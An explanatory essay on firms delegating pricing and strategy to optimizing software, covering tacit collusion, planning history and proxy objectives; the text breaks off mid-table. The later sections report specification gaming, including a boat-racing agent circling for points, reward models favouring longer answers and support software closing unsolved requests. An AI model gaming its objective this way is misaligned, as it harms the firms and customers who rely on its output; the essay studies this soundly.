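# What happens when firms hand strategic decisions to optimizing systems

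## What a firm hands over, and to what kind of system

A firm delegates a decision to an optimizing system when it lets software choose among options by scoring them against a stated objective, a quantity the firm wants to maximize or minimize. The software may be a linear program that works out how much each factory should produce, a learning algorithm that prices hotel rooms, or an AI agent. An AI agent is a language model that has tools, memory and a goal, and takes a series of actions without instructions for each step. Corporate planners have used linear programs for decades, while AI agents that run small businesses are recent. Researchers know most about pricing, because firms automated it early and outsiders can study records of prices and sales.

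### Strategic and operational decisions

Leiblein, Reuer and Zenger (2018), in *What Makes a Decision Strategic?*, call a decision strategic when it is interdependent with the firm's other current decisions, with the decisions of other economic actors, and with decisions at other times. For example, if a supermarket chain promises to match its rivals' prices in all its stores, the promise limits what the chain can pay its suppliers, its rivals will respond, and customers will remember it for years. Marking down yogurt that expires tomorrow is an operational decision because it affects one shelf for one day and no rival will react.

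Pricing software blurs this line. Each price it sets matters little, but thousands of prices set by one rule amount to a pricing policy, and rivals respond to policies. Whoever picks the rule has therefore made a strategic decision, even if nobody at the firm looks at individual prices afterwards. Prices are still an unusual strategic choice because a firm can reverse one within minutes and see its effect on sales within days, whereas a new factory takes years to build and longer to judge. So findings about pricing may not carry over to decisions about capacity or market entry.

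### The parts of a delegated decision

When a hotel uses software to price a double room for a night in May, someone has to give the software an objective, such as revenue over the season, and a set of options, say every price between 80 and 300 euros. The software then forecasts how many guests will book at each price, given the date, the rooms already sold and what nearby hotels charge. A choice rule turns the forecasts into one price. The simplest rule picks the price with the highest expected revenue, though some rules occasionally try a different price to learn from it. The software uses the resulting bookings as feedback to correct its forecasts. Someone also has to decide how much authority the software has, meaning whether the new price goes straight onto the website or waits for a manager to approve it.

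The OECD's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition in G7 Jurisdictions* (2025) describes the steps in commercial pricing software in much the same order. The software may first forecast demand from data on prices, volumes, inventory and customer responsiveness. It may then compare how pricing options would affect revenue, profit or market share, allowing for competitors' responses, and apply the best price.

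A system that chooses a whole business model has the same parts as one that sets room rates. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, a theoretical paper in the journal *Strategy Science*, gives each firm's system a catalogue of business models, a catalogue of outcomes it can record, a library of forecasting rules, and a payoff, which is the firm's discounted cash flow. Both catalogues can be enormous, but they are limited, and in present deployments people decide what goes into them. A retailer's system with no variable for customer segments cannot propose a product range for one segment until a manager adds that variable. A system also cannot weigh an outcome that nobody records. If the hotel records bookings but not complaints, guests' annoyance does not affect the calculation until they stop booking.

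Feedback is also incomplete, because it directly covers only the options a firm has tried. A hotel that charges 150 euros learns how many people book at that price, but nothing directly about how many would have booked at 190. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* bases its argument on this gap, which can mean that better options are never tried.

A firm rarely hands over all of these parts. It may automate the forecast and the choice rule while its managers still set the objective, list the options and make the final decision.

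### Two rival shops

Suppose two shops on the same street sell the same product, and each owner leaves pricing to an employee or a piece of software. Economists call the owner the principal, and the person or program that decides on the owner's behalf the agent. This use of "agent" is much older than AI agents, and it covers even a simple pricing program.

The standard worry is that the agent's choices will serve something other than what the principal wants. An employee may be lazy or have other plans. With software, the trouble often starts with a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real aim. The owner wants a shop that earns well for many years but cannot measure that every week, and so tells the software to maximize this week's takings. Sharma's *From systems of record to systems of trust* describes a larger, hypothetical case, in which a purchasing agent does well on its proxy but harms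 its owner by renegotiating contracts so effectively that a critical supplier collapses.

Each shop's earnings also depend on the other's price. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) uses a market simple enough to work through by hand. In it, 60 customers each buy one unit from the cheaper shop if its price is 4 or less. If the prices are equal, the shops split the customers. The shops set whole-number prices from 0 to 5, and the product costs them nothing.

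If both shops charge 4, each sells 30 units and takes 120. If only one drops to 3, it sells to all 60 customers and takes 180, so each shop has a strong incentive to undercut the other. When both charge 3, each takes 90 and could still gain by dropping to 2, which would bring in 120. When both charge 2, each takes 60, and a shop that dropped to 1 would still take 60, so neither gains by undercutting. A competitive price is one at which no firm gains by changing its own price alone in a single round of competition, which game theorists call a one-shot Nash equilibrium. In this market, 0, 1 and 2 are all competitive prices. The monopoly price is what a single owner of both shops would charge, which is 4, because nobody buys at 5. Prices of 3 and 4 are supracompetitive, meaning above the competitive level.

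But the shops will meet again tomorrow, and this can remove the gain from undercutting. Suppose each shop charges 4 as long as both did so last time, and answers any undercutting with one round at a price of 1 before going back to 4. Suppose also that there is a 95% chance of another round, as there was in the experiment. A shop that undercuts takes 180 now and can expect 28.5 in the next round (95% of 30), or 208.5 in all. A shop that stays at 4 can expect 234 over the same two rounds, so undercutting no longer pays. Normann and colleagues show that this holds whenever the chance of another round is at least two in three.

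If the shops keep their prices at 4 this way without agreement or communication, economists call it tacit collusion. If the owners meet and agree to charge 4, the collusion is explicit and competition law forbids it, though customers pay the same price. Software can also carry out an explicit agreement. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review of the research, mentions a cartel of online poster sellers in the UK who used simple pricing algorithms to coordinate their prices on Amazon.

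### Three degrees of delegation

How much a firm delegates depends mostly on authority. A system can advise, it can act within limits, or it can act alone.

A traditional planning model produces recommendations. A linear program, for example, may calculate the most profitable mix of products for the available machine hours, but the plan has no effect until managers adopt it.

*Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2023) studies a hotel pricing tool that also gives only advice. The data cover nine hotels and millions of price recommendations from an independent software company. Managers could accept a recommendation with one click or open other screens and type in their own price. They changed the price of a given room and date about once a month, while the recommendation changed four times as often. When managers changed a price, they copied the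 recommendation 84% of the time on average, and 95% of the time when the recommended change exceeded 10% of the current price.

So advice can come close to delegation in practice. The managers had the formal right to decide, but they rarely spent the time and attention needed to check a recommendation. Garcia and colleagues conclude that the machine held the "real authority", a term they take from the economics of organizations. They also found a conflict between the software company and the managers, even though both wanted higher revenue. Changing a price is a chore for a manager but almost effortless for software, so the company has a reason to exaggerate its recommendations to get managers to act. Garcia and colleagues estimate that recommended changes were about 1.2 times as large as the software's information justified.

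Garcia and colleagues then estimated what full delegation would have done. The existing arrangement reduced the expected loss from wrong prices by only 1 to 2% compared with never changing prices. Letting the software set prices directly would have reduced it by 4 to 36%, depending on the hotel, mostly because prices would have changed more often. These figures come from a model fitted to nine hotels, not from a trial in which any hotel gave up control. They suggest that a human check costs money and may add little when it usually amounts to a click.

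Other tools act within limits. Garcia and colleagues note that some pricing companies let the algorithm make any change within a set price range but require human approval for changes outside it. *Human-machine interactions in pricing*, by Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, studies a looser form of control at the online retailer Zalando, where algorithms set most prices and a price stands unless an employee notices it and overrides it.

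A system acts alone when nobody reviews its individual choices. The AI agents that have run small shops come closest to acting alone, because a single agent may set prices, order stock and write to suppliers. The table below compares such an agent with a planning model and a hotel tool. The agent fits the definition of an optimizing system more loosely than the other two, because it may never calculate an explicit score for each option.

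| Part of the decision | Planning model | Hotel pricing tool | AI agent running a shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Profit or cost over the planning period | Room revenue | A written instruction, such as to make a profit |
| Options | Output levels within capacity | A price for each room and date | Whatever its tools allow |
| Forecast | Demand and cost figures from planners | Estimated demand at each price | Mostly implicit in the text the model generates |
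| Choice rule | Best-scoring plan | Best-scoring price, perhaps exaggerated | No fixed formula |
| Feedback | New figures from planners | Bookings | Sales, messages and notes in its memory |
| Authority | Advises management | Advises the hotel manager | Acts alone, or within limits that its owner sets |

People seem more willing to delegate to an algorithm when they can override it. Normann and colleagues had 300 participants play the two-shop game in laboratories in Düsseldorf and Potsdam. One group set prices themselves, a second could take recommendations from an algorithm and override them, and a third could hand over pricing for an entire repeated game. The algorithm had already learned the strategy described above, charging 4 and punishing undercutting with a price of 1. More participants adopted it when they could override it, and adoption ranged from 45% to 86% across the groups and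 games.

Full delegation raised prices in the first of five games, but by the last game prices were higher in the group that had no algorithm. Participants had overridden the algorithm's recommendations or undercut its price, which discouraged others from adopting it. A laboratory game with six possible prices is much simpler than a real market, but the result is a reason not to assume that a system trained against other algorithms will behave the same way among people.

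### How far delegation had gone by 2026

No official survey measures delegation directly, and the nearest figures concern pricing. Lombardelli and Patel (2026), in *This time it's personal*, report on a Bank of England survey of more than 1,600 firms between November 2025 and January 2026. In consumer-facing sectors, 21% of firms used algorithms, including AI, to adjust prices in response to data on demand, capacity or competitors' prices. Firms expected the share to reach 31% within a year. The question did not separate software that recommends prices from software that sets them, so the share of firms that let software set prices is probably lower.

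Some markets moved much earlier. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* cites an estimate that algorithms helped price about a third of the 1,600 top products on Amazon by 2015. Lombardelli and Patel found that the share of UK hotel room rates that change at least once a month rose from about 15% in 2005 to roughly 80%. Frequent changes are only indirect evidence of automation, but they would be hard to manage by hand.

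Surveys of overall AI use by firms give very different totals. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) used a US Census Bureau survey that about 117,000 businesses answered, a response rate of around 10%. It found that 18% of US firms used AI in some business function from November 2025 to January 2026. Weighted by employment, the figure is 32%, because large firms used AI more. *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area* (Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues) found that about 70% of euro area firms reported some use of AI in December 2025, though only 7% called their use significant.

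Much of this gap probably comes from differences between the surveys. The European figure includes firms that are only experimenting with AI, whereas the US survey covers use in the previous two weeks. Ferrando and colleagues also cite a separate study that puts AI use in the United States at about 70%. US figures from before and after November 2025 are not directly comparable either, because the Census Bureau changed its question that month from AI use in "producing goods or services" to use in "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). Under the new wording, the US share stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*.

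About 8% of all US firms used AI in "strategy and business development". That was 45% of the firms that used AI, second only to the 52% that used it in sales and marketing. The 8% is best read as a rough ceiling on the share of firms that had delegated strategic choices to AI, because a firm can use AI in its strategy work without letting it choose the strategy. Bonney and colleagues found that workers used generative AI mainly for writing and editing, searching for information and analyzing documents, and that 66% of the firms using AI did so only to support tasks that people still performed. The 8% leaves out older planning software that firms may not think of as AI.

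French data show a similar pattern. *AI is gaining ground in French firms* (Genre and Parpais, 2026) reports a survey of some 7,000 firms conducted for the Banque de France between February and April 2026. Of firms with 20 or more employees, 67% used generative AI, mostly as an experiment or to a limited extent. Only a quarter of those users had specialized tools, a category that covers both AI agents and coding tools, so the share with agents must be smaller. Among all firms using AI, 74% used it mainly for support functions such as marketing, administration and accounting.

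Commentary sometimes claims more than these numbers support. Sharma writes that boards are "increasingly reallocating decision rights to autonomous systems" but gives no figures for how many have done so. The argument of *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* assumes that firms will one day delegate strategy entirely, but the paper reports no known case of an AI system deployed as an "end-to-end" strategist. It describes separate modules instead. Language models help draft proposals, such as a pricing scheme or a product road map, forecasting systems estimate demand or capacity use, and optimization software helps choose among the alternatives.

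## Corporate planning and optimization before AI agents

Companies have tried to replace managers' judgment with formal procedures since at least the early 1950s, when oil firms began using linear programming to plan refineries. Later procedures covered whole corporations and differed a good deal in what information they needed and how much of the decision they made.

### Linear programming in oil refineries

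A linear program maximizes or minimizes a quantity such as profit, subject to limits such as the stock of raw materials. It assumes every effect is proportional, so making twice as much gasoline uses twice as much of each ingredient and earns twice the profit.

Gasoline suited linear programming because refiners mix it from several components and every mixture has to meet technical standards. Charnes, Cooper and Mellon (1952) applied the method to aircraft fuel in *Blending aviation gasolines*. Their formulation found blends that met ignition and volatility requirements, according to *Chemical and Petroleum*, a history from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research.

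An IBM manual, *Linear Programming Gasoline Blending* (1965), teaches the method with two products, regular and premium gasoline. A smaller example with invented numbers shows how it works. Suppose a refinery has 6,000 barrels a day of an ordinary component and 4,000 barrels of a high-octane one. A barrel of regular needs three quarters of a barrel of the ordinary component and a quarter of the high-octane one, and earns $2. A barrel of premium needs half a barrel of each and earns $3. If R and P are the barrels of regular and premium, the refinery has to solve this problem:

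- Maximize 2R + 3P
- Ordinary component: 0.75R + 0.5P ≤ 6,000
- High-octane component: 0.25R + 0.5P ≤ 4,000
- R and P cannot be negative

If the refinery makes only premium, the high-octane component runs out at 8,000 barrels and the profit is $24,000. If it makes only regular, the ordinary component runs out at 8,000 barrels and the profit is $16,000. The best plan is 4,000 barrels of regular and 6,000 of premium, which uses up both components and earns $26,000. Because profit and component use are proportional to output, a best plan always lies at a corner of the range of possible plans, where limits meet. The standard algorithm moves from corner to corner until the profit stops rising.

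The solution also puts a value on each component, which helps the firm decide what to buy. With one more barrel of the high-octane component, the refinery could make three more barrels of premium and two fewer of regular, and earn $5 more. An extra barrel of the ordinary component would add only $1.

But small changes in the inputs can change the plan completely. If premium earned more than $4 a barrel, the best plan would be to stop making regular. The model has no term for the filling stations that would lose customers, or for the fall in the price of premium as more of it reached the market.

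Even small improvements were valuable at the scale of a real refinery. Manne, in *Petroleum Refinery Operations Scheduling*, studied blending at the Union Oil Company of California, an operation that grossed on the order of $100 million a year. By 1960 refineries used linear programming widely, according to *Computing Tetraethyl-Lead Requirements in a Linear-Programming Format* (Kawaratani, Ullman and Dantzig, 1960). Refiners added lead to gasoline to raise its octane rating, but the amount they needed was not proportional to the other ingredients, so the paper recast the calculation in linear form.

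Planning models soon extended beyond blending. *A Model for Programming and Sensitivity Analysis in an Integrated Oil Company* (Charnes, Mellon and Cooper, 1954) covered an entire hypothetical oil company, from production and refining to transport and marketing, and included taxes. The model combined in one calculation decisions that separate departments would normally make.

### Procedures for whole corporations

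A board considering a new industry has nothing as exact as the recipes and limits that a refinery's engineers know. The planning methods of the 1960s and 1970s were meant to give boards a procedure anyway.

Igor Ansoff developed the best-known early version of strategic planning, and his book *Corporate Strategy* (1965) helped make the practice popular. In *Rethinking Strategic Planning*, Mintzberg quotes Ansoff's 1964 description of the method. The firm sets objectives, works out where it stands and measures the gap between the two. It then looks for a strategy that would close the gap. If a strategy closes only part of it, the firm accepts that strategy provisionally and looks for another.

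Suppose a company wants a profit of $50 million in five years and expects $35 million from its present business, leaving a gap of $15 million. It provisionally accepts a new product line that should bring in $10 million and keeps looking for another $5 million. Unlike a linear program, this procedure stops at the first combination that is good enough. It also only tests strategies, so somebody still has to think of the product line.

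The Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, offered a simpler tool around 1970. Its growth-share matrix sorts a corporation's businesses into four boxes by market growth and relative market share, which is a business's share divided by that of its largest rival. The consultants reasoned that costs fall as a firm gains experience in making something, so the market leader should have the lowest costs, and that a business in a growing market needs cash to keep up. They prescribed a strategy for each box.

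| | High relative share | Low relative share |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast-growing market** | Star: invest to keep the lead | Question mark: invest enough to become the leader, or get out |
| **Slow-growing market** | Cash cow: invest little and use the cash elsewhere | Dog: sell or close |

The matrix needs only two numbers for each business, so it was easy to apply to dozens of businesses at once. But both numbers are proxies, and they depend on how managers define the market. A firm that makes cargo bicycles may dominate the cargo bicycle market but have a tiny share of the overall bicycle market. The same business could therefore be classed as a cash cow or a dog, and the matrix provides no way to determine which market definition is right.

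The PIMS database (Profit Impact of Market Strategies) was an attempt to replace such reasoning with statistics. It grew out of internal research at General Electric and collected figures on market share, product quality, investment and profit from hundreds of businesses in many companies. Analysts used these figures to estimate what return to expect from a business with given characteristics. In a well-known 1975 article, Buzzell, Gale and Sultan reported that a market share 10 percentage points higher was associated with a pretax return on investment about 5 points higher.

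This result seemed to support buying market share, but a correlation across businesses does not show what happens when one firm cuts its prices to gain share. A good product or capable management can raise both share and profit. If several rivals follow the same advice, they cannot all gain share, and the price war may cost them more than the extra share would have been worth.

### General Electric's planners

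Mintzberg calls General Electric's planning system the best known in America. The company had 43 strategic business units and a strategic planning staff of 200 at headquarters, according to the Harvard case study *GE's Two-Decade Transformation*. Jack Welch, who became chief executive in 1981, cut that staff by half. He complained of "questioners and checkers" who slowed the company down. The head of the major appliance group told *Business Week* about taking back control of the business from "an isolated bureaucracy" of planners.

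Planners often blamed their failures on a lack of support from top management. Mintzberg argues that the General Electric episode refutes this excuse, since few techniques ever had more support than planning had there. The episode is weaker evidence that planning itself does not work. Welch was cutting all the large headquarters groups, and a staff of 100 planners is still large. The manager was complaining about who controlled the business, and might have made the same complaint about a good plan imposed from headquarters.

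### American Airlines and the price of a seat

While General Electric was cutting its planners, American Airlines was giving more of its decisions to mathematical models. An unsold seat is worthless once the plane has left, so an airline has to decide whether to sell it cheaply now or keep it for a business traveler who may book later at full fare. American had been working on the problem since the early 1960s.

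*Yield Management at American Airlines* (Smith, Leimkuhler and Darrow, 1992) describes how the airline split a problem too large to solve at once into three smaller ones. Overbooking models calculated how many reservations to accept beyond the plane's capacity, because some passengers do not show up. Discount allocation set the number of seats to offer at each reduced fare. Traffic management dealt with competition between routes, since a seat from Tulsa to Dallas may be worth more to a passenger who is flying on to London. The airline then combined the three results to set the number of seats for sale in each category.

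American estimated that the system had brought in $1.4 billion over three years, and expected it to bring in more than $500 million a year from then on. These figures are the airline's own and depend on an estimate of what it would have earned without the system. A rival's account suggests that the effect was large. Donald Burr ran the low-cost airline PEOPLExpress. In remarks quoted by MIT OpenCourseWare, he said the company had been profitable until American attacked it with its "Ultimate Super Savers" fares, and then began to lose $50 million a month. Yield management made such an attack affordable because American could match a low fare on seats it expected to fly empty and keep other seats for passengers who would pay more. But Burr was explaining his own company's defeat, and his account doesn't separate the effect of the software from that of the fares.

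American's system worked on a much narrower problem than General Electric's planners did. It made thousands of similar decisions a day, and the airline soon learned how many passengers had turned up. Managers still decided to launch the discount fares and fight PEOPLExpress.

### The case against planning

Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who had built the field. Russell Ackoff, a founder of operational research (the use of mathematical models to improve decisions), argued in *The Future of Operational Research Is Past* (1979) that managers usually face "messes", in which many changing problems affect one another, rather than separate, well-defined problems. An analyst who isolates one problem from a mess can find the best solution to the model and still make the whole situation worse. The refinery that gives up regular gasoline would be an example.

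In *Managing Our Way to Economic Decline* (1980), Hayes and Abernathy blamed part of America's loss of competitiveness on executives who ran businesses from a distance by short-term financial measures such as return on investment. A manager can raise this year's return by postponing a new factory or a research program, and the damage may only appear years later. Hayes and Abernathy were writing about human managers, but postponing the factory would also raise the score of software given the same objective.

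Mintzberg made the most systematic case, in 1994, and described three fallacies.

The fallacy of predetermination is the belief that a firm can forecast the world well enough to fix its course. Ansoff defined a firm's planning horizon as the period over which it can forecast to within about 20%. Mintzberg asks how a firm could know how long that period is. Unlike seasonal patterns, new technologies and sudden price rises do not repeat. Mintzberg cites a review by Hogarth and Makridakis that found forecasts of two years or more to be "notoriously inaccurate".

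The fallacy of detachment is the belief that senior managers can make strategy from summaries while others carry it out. Mintzberg argues that hard data arrive late, leave out whatever can't be counted, and lose important details when they are added up. His example is the First World War battle of Passchendaele, where commanders who had not seen the battlefield sent men to advance through deep mud. He thinks good strategists learn from details and from trying things, so the people who carry out a strategy also help form it.

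The fallacy of formalization is the belief that a series of steps can create a strategy. Analysis breaks things into parts, but creating a strategy means combining parts in a way nobody had considered. Mintzberg searched planning diagrams for a box that explained how this happens and found none. Planning also works with a firm's existing categories, such as divisions and product types, although real strategic change often means redrawing them. Mintzberg concludes that planning can only work out the consequences of strategies that people already have. The second part of *Rethinking Strategic Planning* (1994) therefore has planners supply analysis before a strategy is chosen and turn the strategy into programs afterwards.

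Mintzberg reached the same conclusion about computers, writing that the promises of artificial intelligence and expert systems "never materialized at the strategy level" and that planning "never learned". The second criticism is dated, since learning algorithms now use feedback to correct their forecasts. The complaint about categories still applies to any system that can choose only from options and outcomes that people have listed for it.

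Ansoff had already replied in the *Strategic Management Journal* in 1991 to an earlier version of this critique. He argued that learning by trial and error suits a firm whose surroundings change slowly. When markets change faster than a firm can respond, he argued, thinking ahead saves time, and a firm that waits to learn from its mistakes may not recover from them. He therefore thought an unpredictable world made plans more necessary, whereas Mintzberg thought it made them useless.

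### Whether firms that plan do better

Mintzberg also wrote that the many studies meant to prove that planning pays had never done so. One of the reviews cited for this was Boyd's *Strategic Planning and Financial Performance* (1991), a meta-analysis of 29 samples covering 2,496 organizations. It found modest correlations between planning and nine measures of performance, along with extensive measurement problems. Capon, Farley and Hulbert, in *Strategic Planning and Financial Performance*, pointed out that Boyd had left out their large study of Fortune 500 manufacturers, which also found a small positive relationship. Miller and Cardinal's *Strategic-Planning and Firm Performance* (1994) pooled 26 studies and concluded that planning improves both growth and profitability.

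In *Does Strategic Planning Improve Organizational Performance?*, George, Walker and Monster (2019) combined 87 correlations between strategic planning and performance from 31 studies of companies and public bodies. The average correlation was 0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.19 to 0.27. That is small to moderate on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Differences in planning would account for about 5% of the differences in performance.

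Even this figure is probably too high. Most of the studies took both measures from the same survey, and a manager who reports careful planning may also give a flattering account of the results. Studies that used separate sources for the two measures found correlations about 0.16 lower. The link was strongest when researchers measured whether an organization reached its goals, and much weaker when they measured efficiency. This is partly to be expected, because setting goals is part of planning.

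Journals may also be less likely to publish studies that find no effect. George and colleagues ran two statistical tests for this, and one showed a significant problem. Study design may matter too. Another meta-analysis, *Thirty-five years of strategic planning and firm performance research*, covered 39 studies and 5,223 firms and examined whether choices such as how researchers defined planning and whether they controlled for industry could explain the studies' inconsistent results.

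Some of the correlation may also exist because profitable firms can afford planning departments, rather than because planning improves performance. Amoo, Lodorfos and Mahtab (2022), in *Over Half a Century of Strategic Planning Performance Research*, add that many studies sorted firms into crude categories, such as planners and non-planners, without checking whether the firms carried out their plans.

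The evidence on uncertainty favors Ansoff. Hamann, Halw and Guenther (2022), in *Meta-analysis of the corporate planning–organizational performance relationship*, examined 183 samples and found a stronger link between planning and performance in uncertain environments than in stable ones, although the result depended on how researchers measured planning and performance. Some older studies fit this pattern. Phillips and Peterson (1999), in *Strategic Planning and Firm Performance*, note that planning was associated with worse performance in trucking and banking when regulation limited firms' choices in both industries.

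George and colleagues conclude that critics such as Mintzberg lack empirical support. That is a fair reply to the claim that planning harms firms by making them rigid, but it does not answer the claim that planning cannot create a strategy. A firm whose founder has a good idea may do better by planning its execution carefully, and this would count as a success for planning in all of these studies. The studies also do not test what would happen if a procedure made the decision alone, because managers in the firms they cover could still reject the plan.

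### What managers still had to do

None of these tools could choose its own objective. The refinery model maximizes daily profit because someone programmed it to, and it could also be set to minimize cost or maximize output. Ansoff's method starts from objectives that the firm has already set. The growth-share matrix has an objective built in, since it treats a business mainly as a source or user of cash, and managers who adopted it accepted that view of their company, knowingly or not.

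People also had to notice when a model no longer fitted the world. A linear program gives an answer that is exactly right for the numbers it contains, and the answer looks just as precise when those numbers are out of date. Kawaratani and colleagues, for example, worked hard to fit lead into their model. The US government began to phase lead out of gasoline in the 1970s, and a blending program written before then would have kept adding it until someone changed the limits.

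## Turning what a firm wants into a target

The engineers who programmed a refinery could write its objective in one line, because they knew the recipes and the prices. Most of what firms want is harder to write down. A company that automates its customer support wants to solve customers' problems and keep them for years, but it may tell the software to maximize the number of requests it closes.

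Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, draw on economists' work on why contracts have gaps to explain why such objectives fall short. Designers cannot think of every situation, and they may decide that covering one they have thought of is not worth the effort. Some of what they care about may be impossible to express in a form that a machine can learn from. They may also leave gaps on purpose because they plan to revise the objective after seeing some results. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore regard faulty objectives as routine rather than accidental. In one of their examples, OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for points. The system learned to circle around the targets that earned points without ever finishing the race.

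### How pushing harder on a metric can destroy value

Suppose the support software has 10 units of effort to divide between solving customers' problems (service) and closing requests it hasn't solved (gaming). Each unit of service adds 2 to the metric and 3 to the true value for the firm. Each unit of gaming adds 4 to the metric, because closing an unsolved request is quick, but subtracts 1 from the true value, because it annoys the customer.

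| Plan | Service | Gaming | Metric | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All service | 10 | 0 | 20 | 30 |
| Even split | 5 | 5 | 30 | 10 |
| All gaming | 0 | 10 | 40 | −10 |

Each unit of effort that moves from service to gaming raises the metric by 2 and lowers the true value by 4. Once all 10 units have moved, a manager who watches only the metric has seen it double from 20 to 40, while the firm has gone from gaining 30 to losing 10. The true value reaches zero when the metric is at 35, with 2.5 units of effort still going into service.

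A weaker optimizer would do less damage. A program that tries only small changes to last month's routine may never find that it can close requests without solving them, and would stay near 20 and 30. The firm might not have seen the danger in its records. If its employees had all done honest service and differed only in how hard they worked, the metric and the true value would have risen and fallen together, and the number of closed requests would have looked like an excellent measure.

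Software does not need a selfish motive to behave this way. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *When AI Follows the Rules but Misses the Point*, finance professor Wei Jiang gives the hypothetical example of a program told to buy back a company's shares at the best moments. The program might trade in patterns that look just like insider trading, although nobody programmed it to cheat. Bonuses, duties and threats of punishment work on people because people have interests of their own, but they give a firm little control over a program.

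### Weak incentives for a job that is only partly measured

Economists worked out much of this problem for human employees. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder. Critics replied that teachers would drill the basic skills that tests cover and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

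In the model, an agent divides effort among several tasks. Effort has a private cost for the agent, C, and produces a benefit for the principal, B. The principal sees only measures that contain random errors, and pays a fixed wage plus a commission on each measure. The agent dislikes risk and wants compensation when pay depends on a noisy measure. The commissions that give the two parties the largest joint gain are:

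α = (I + r[Cᵢⱼ]Σ)⁻¹B′

Here α is the list of commissions, and B′ lists the extra benefit from a little more effort on each task. Σ describes the errors in the measures, r is the agent's dislike of risk, and I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. The entries Cᵢⱼ show how more effort on one task changes the cost of further effort on that task or another. If the measures were exact, Σ would be zero and each commission would equal the full extra benefit listed in B′ for that task.

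Now suppose there are two tasks, and nobody can measure the second. The commission on the first becomes:

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

The term σ₁² is the variance of the error in the first measure. C₁₂ is positive when effort on one task makes the other more costly, as it does for a teacher with limited hours. If the measure of basic skills is exact, the denominator is 1. With C₂₂ at 1, C₁₂ at 0.5 and the benefit of more basic skills at 4, the best commission is 4 if creative thinking is worth nothing to the school, 2 if it is also worth 4, and zero if it is worth 8. The commission falls even though the measure of basic skills is exact, because it draws effort away from creative thinking, which the school cannot measure.

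Holmstrom and Milgrom also show when a fixed wage is best, using the example of a contractor who remodels a house. The homeowner can easily measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless without them. The contractor is happy to work up to a certain number of hours and does not mind how they are spent. With a fixed wage, the homeowner can ask for a sensible division of those hours and get it. Any bonus for speed, however small, gives the contractor a reason to put all the effort into speed. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even if the contractor does not mind risk.

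The theory fits some facts about pay. American fast-food franchisees at the time paid royalties of at most 10% of sales, while managers of chain-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay. The two kinds of restaurant were otherwise very similar. Holmstrom and Milgrom's explanation is that franchisees have a reason to protect the long-term value of their restaurants because they own it, whereas a manager on commission might neglect it. But people who buy a franchise may also differ from people who take a salaried job, which could explain part of the contrast.

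This result does not transfer directly to software. A firm cannot weaken a program's incentive by scaling down its reward, because the plan that maximizes half of profit also maximizes profit. Removing the reward does not work either, because a program has no equivalent of a contractor's willingness to do a decent job for a fixed wage. Weakening the incentive has to mean something else, such as stopping the search early or giving the measured quantity less weight relative to other terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest, for example, that a self-driving car may need a smaller reward for speed so that its much less reliable rewards for cooperating with other drivers have an effect.

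### Four ways a proxy can fail

These problems are instances of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

In regressional failure, the measure equals the goal plus random error, so choosing the option with the highest measure also tends to choose one with a large error. Suppose a retail chain promotes the store manager with the highest sales, and half of the variation in sales comes from skill and half from luck. If a manager's sales are 20% above average, about half of that lead is probably luck. Every imperfect measure has this problem, but the harm is usually small because the manager with the highest sales is still the best bet. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this kind of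 failure as apparently the easiest to beat, since statistical methods can correct for the expected error.

Extremal failure occurs when optimization goes beyond the range in which the relationship held. If a retailer finds that discounts of 5% and 10% raise profit in proportion, its software may then try 60%. The retailer's formula may always have been too simple, missing a curve that did not show at small discounts. Or customers may behave differently at 60% because they suspect something is wrong with the product.

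In causal failure, the measure and the goal are correlated, but raising the measure does not raise the goal. The correlation between market share and return on investment in the PIMS database may be an example. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models. If informative answers tend to be longer, a model that scores answers may learn to reward length. Training a second model to get high scores from the first then produces longer answers that are no better.

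Adversarial failure occurs when someone else, with different goals, responds to the measure. In a well-known story that may not be true, British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, so people began to breed cobras. An online marketplace that ranks sellers by customer ratings gives them a reason to buy fake ratings. According to the 2022 paper, its experiments probably did not capture this kind of failure, because its models were too weak to manipulate their scores. The paper warns against extending its results to more capable models.

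Optimizing hard for a flawed measure is sometimes useless and sometimes harmful. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that which of these happens depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount. If such gaps are not especially rare, a thorough search is likely to find them. For example, a purchasing program that compares a million quotes may choose one with a misplaced decimal point, an error it would probably not encounter if it compared only ten.

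### What happens to the things an objective leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study objectives that are correct but incomplete. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and wants more of each. Resources are limited, so the attributes cannot all keep rising. The person gives a machine an objective that covers only J of the attributes (J < L), and the machine maximizes it.

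Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The objective includes only revenue and engagement quality. With invented starting values, and with no value allowed to fall below zero, the process might look like this:

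| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Objective | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
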